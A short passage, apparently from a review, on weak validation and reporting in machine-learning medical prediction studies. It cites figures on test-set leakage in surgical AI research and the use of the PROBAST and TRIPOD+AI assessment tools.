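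*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) covers a different field but illustrates how hard it is to judge studies from their papers. In 37.2% of 43 studies, it was unclear whether the researchers had kept the test set untouched. Only 26.7% of 45 studies had no apparent source of leakage, and the same share mishandled grouped data, such as several images from one patient.

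Poor reporting also limits what reviewers can conclude. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it reviewed did not describe their safeguards against leakage. The review team expected a full PROBAST+AI rating to mostly measure missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) provides a system for scoring how completely papers report the TRIPOD+AI items, which should make reporting easier to compare across fields.

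None of these reviews counts how many papers repeat a comparison with matched histories or retrain a model without a suspected shortcut, so we don't know how common these checks are. Outside groups can run most of the checks only if they have the code.
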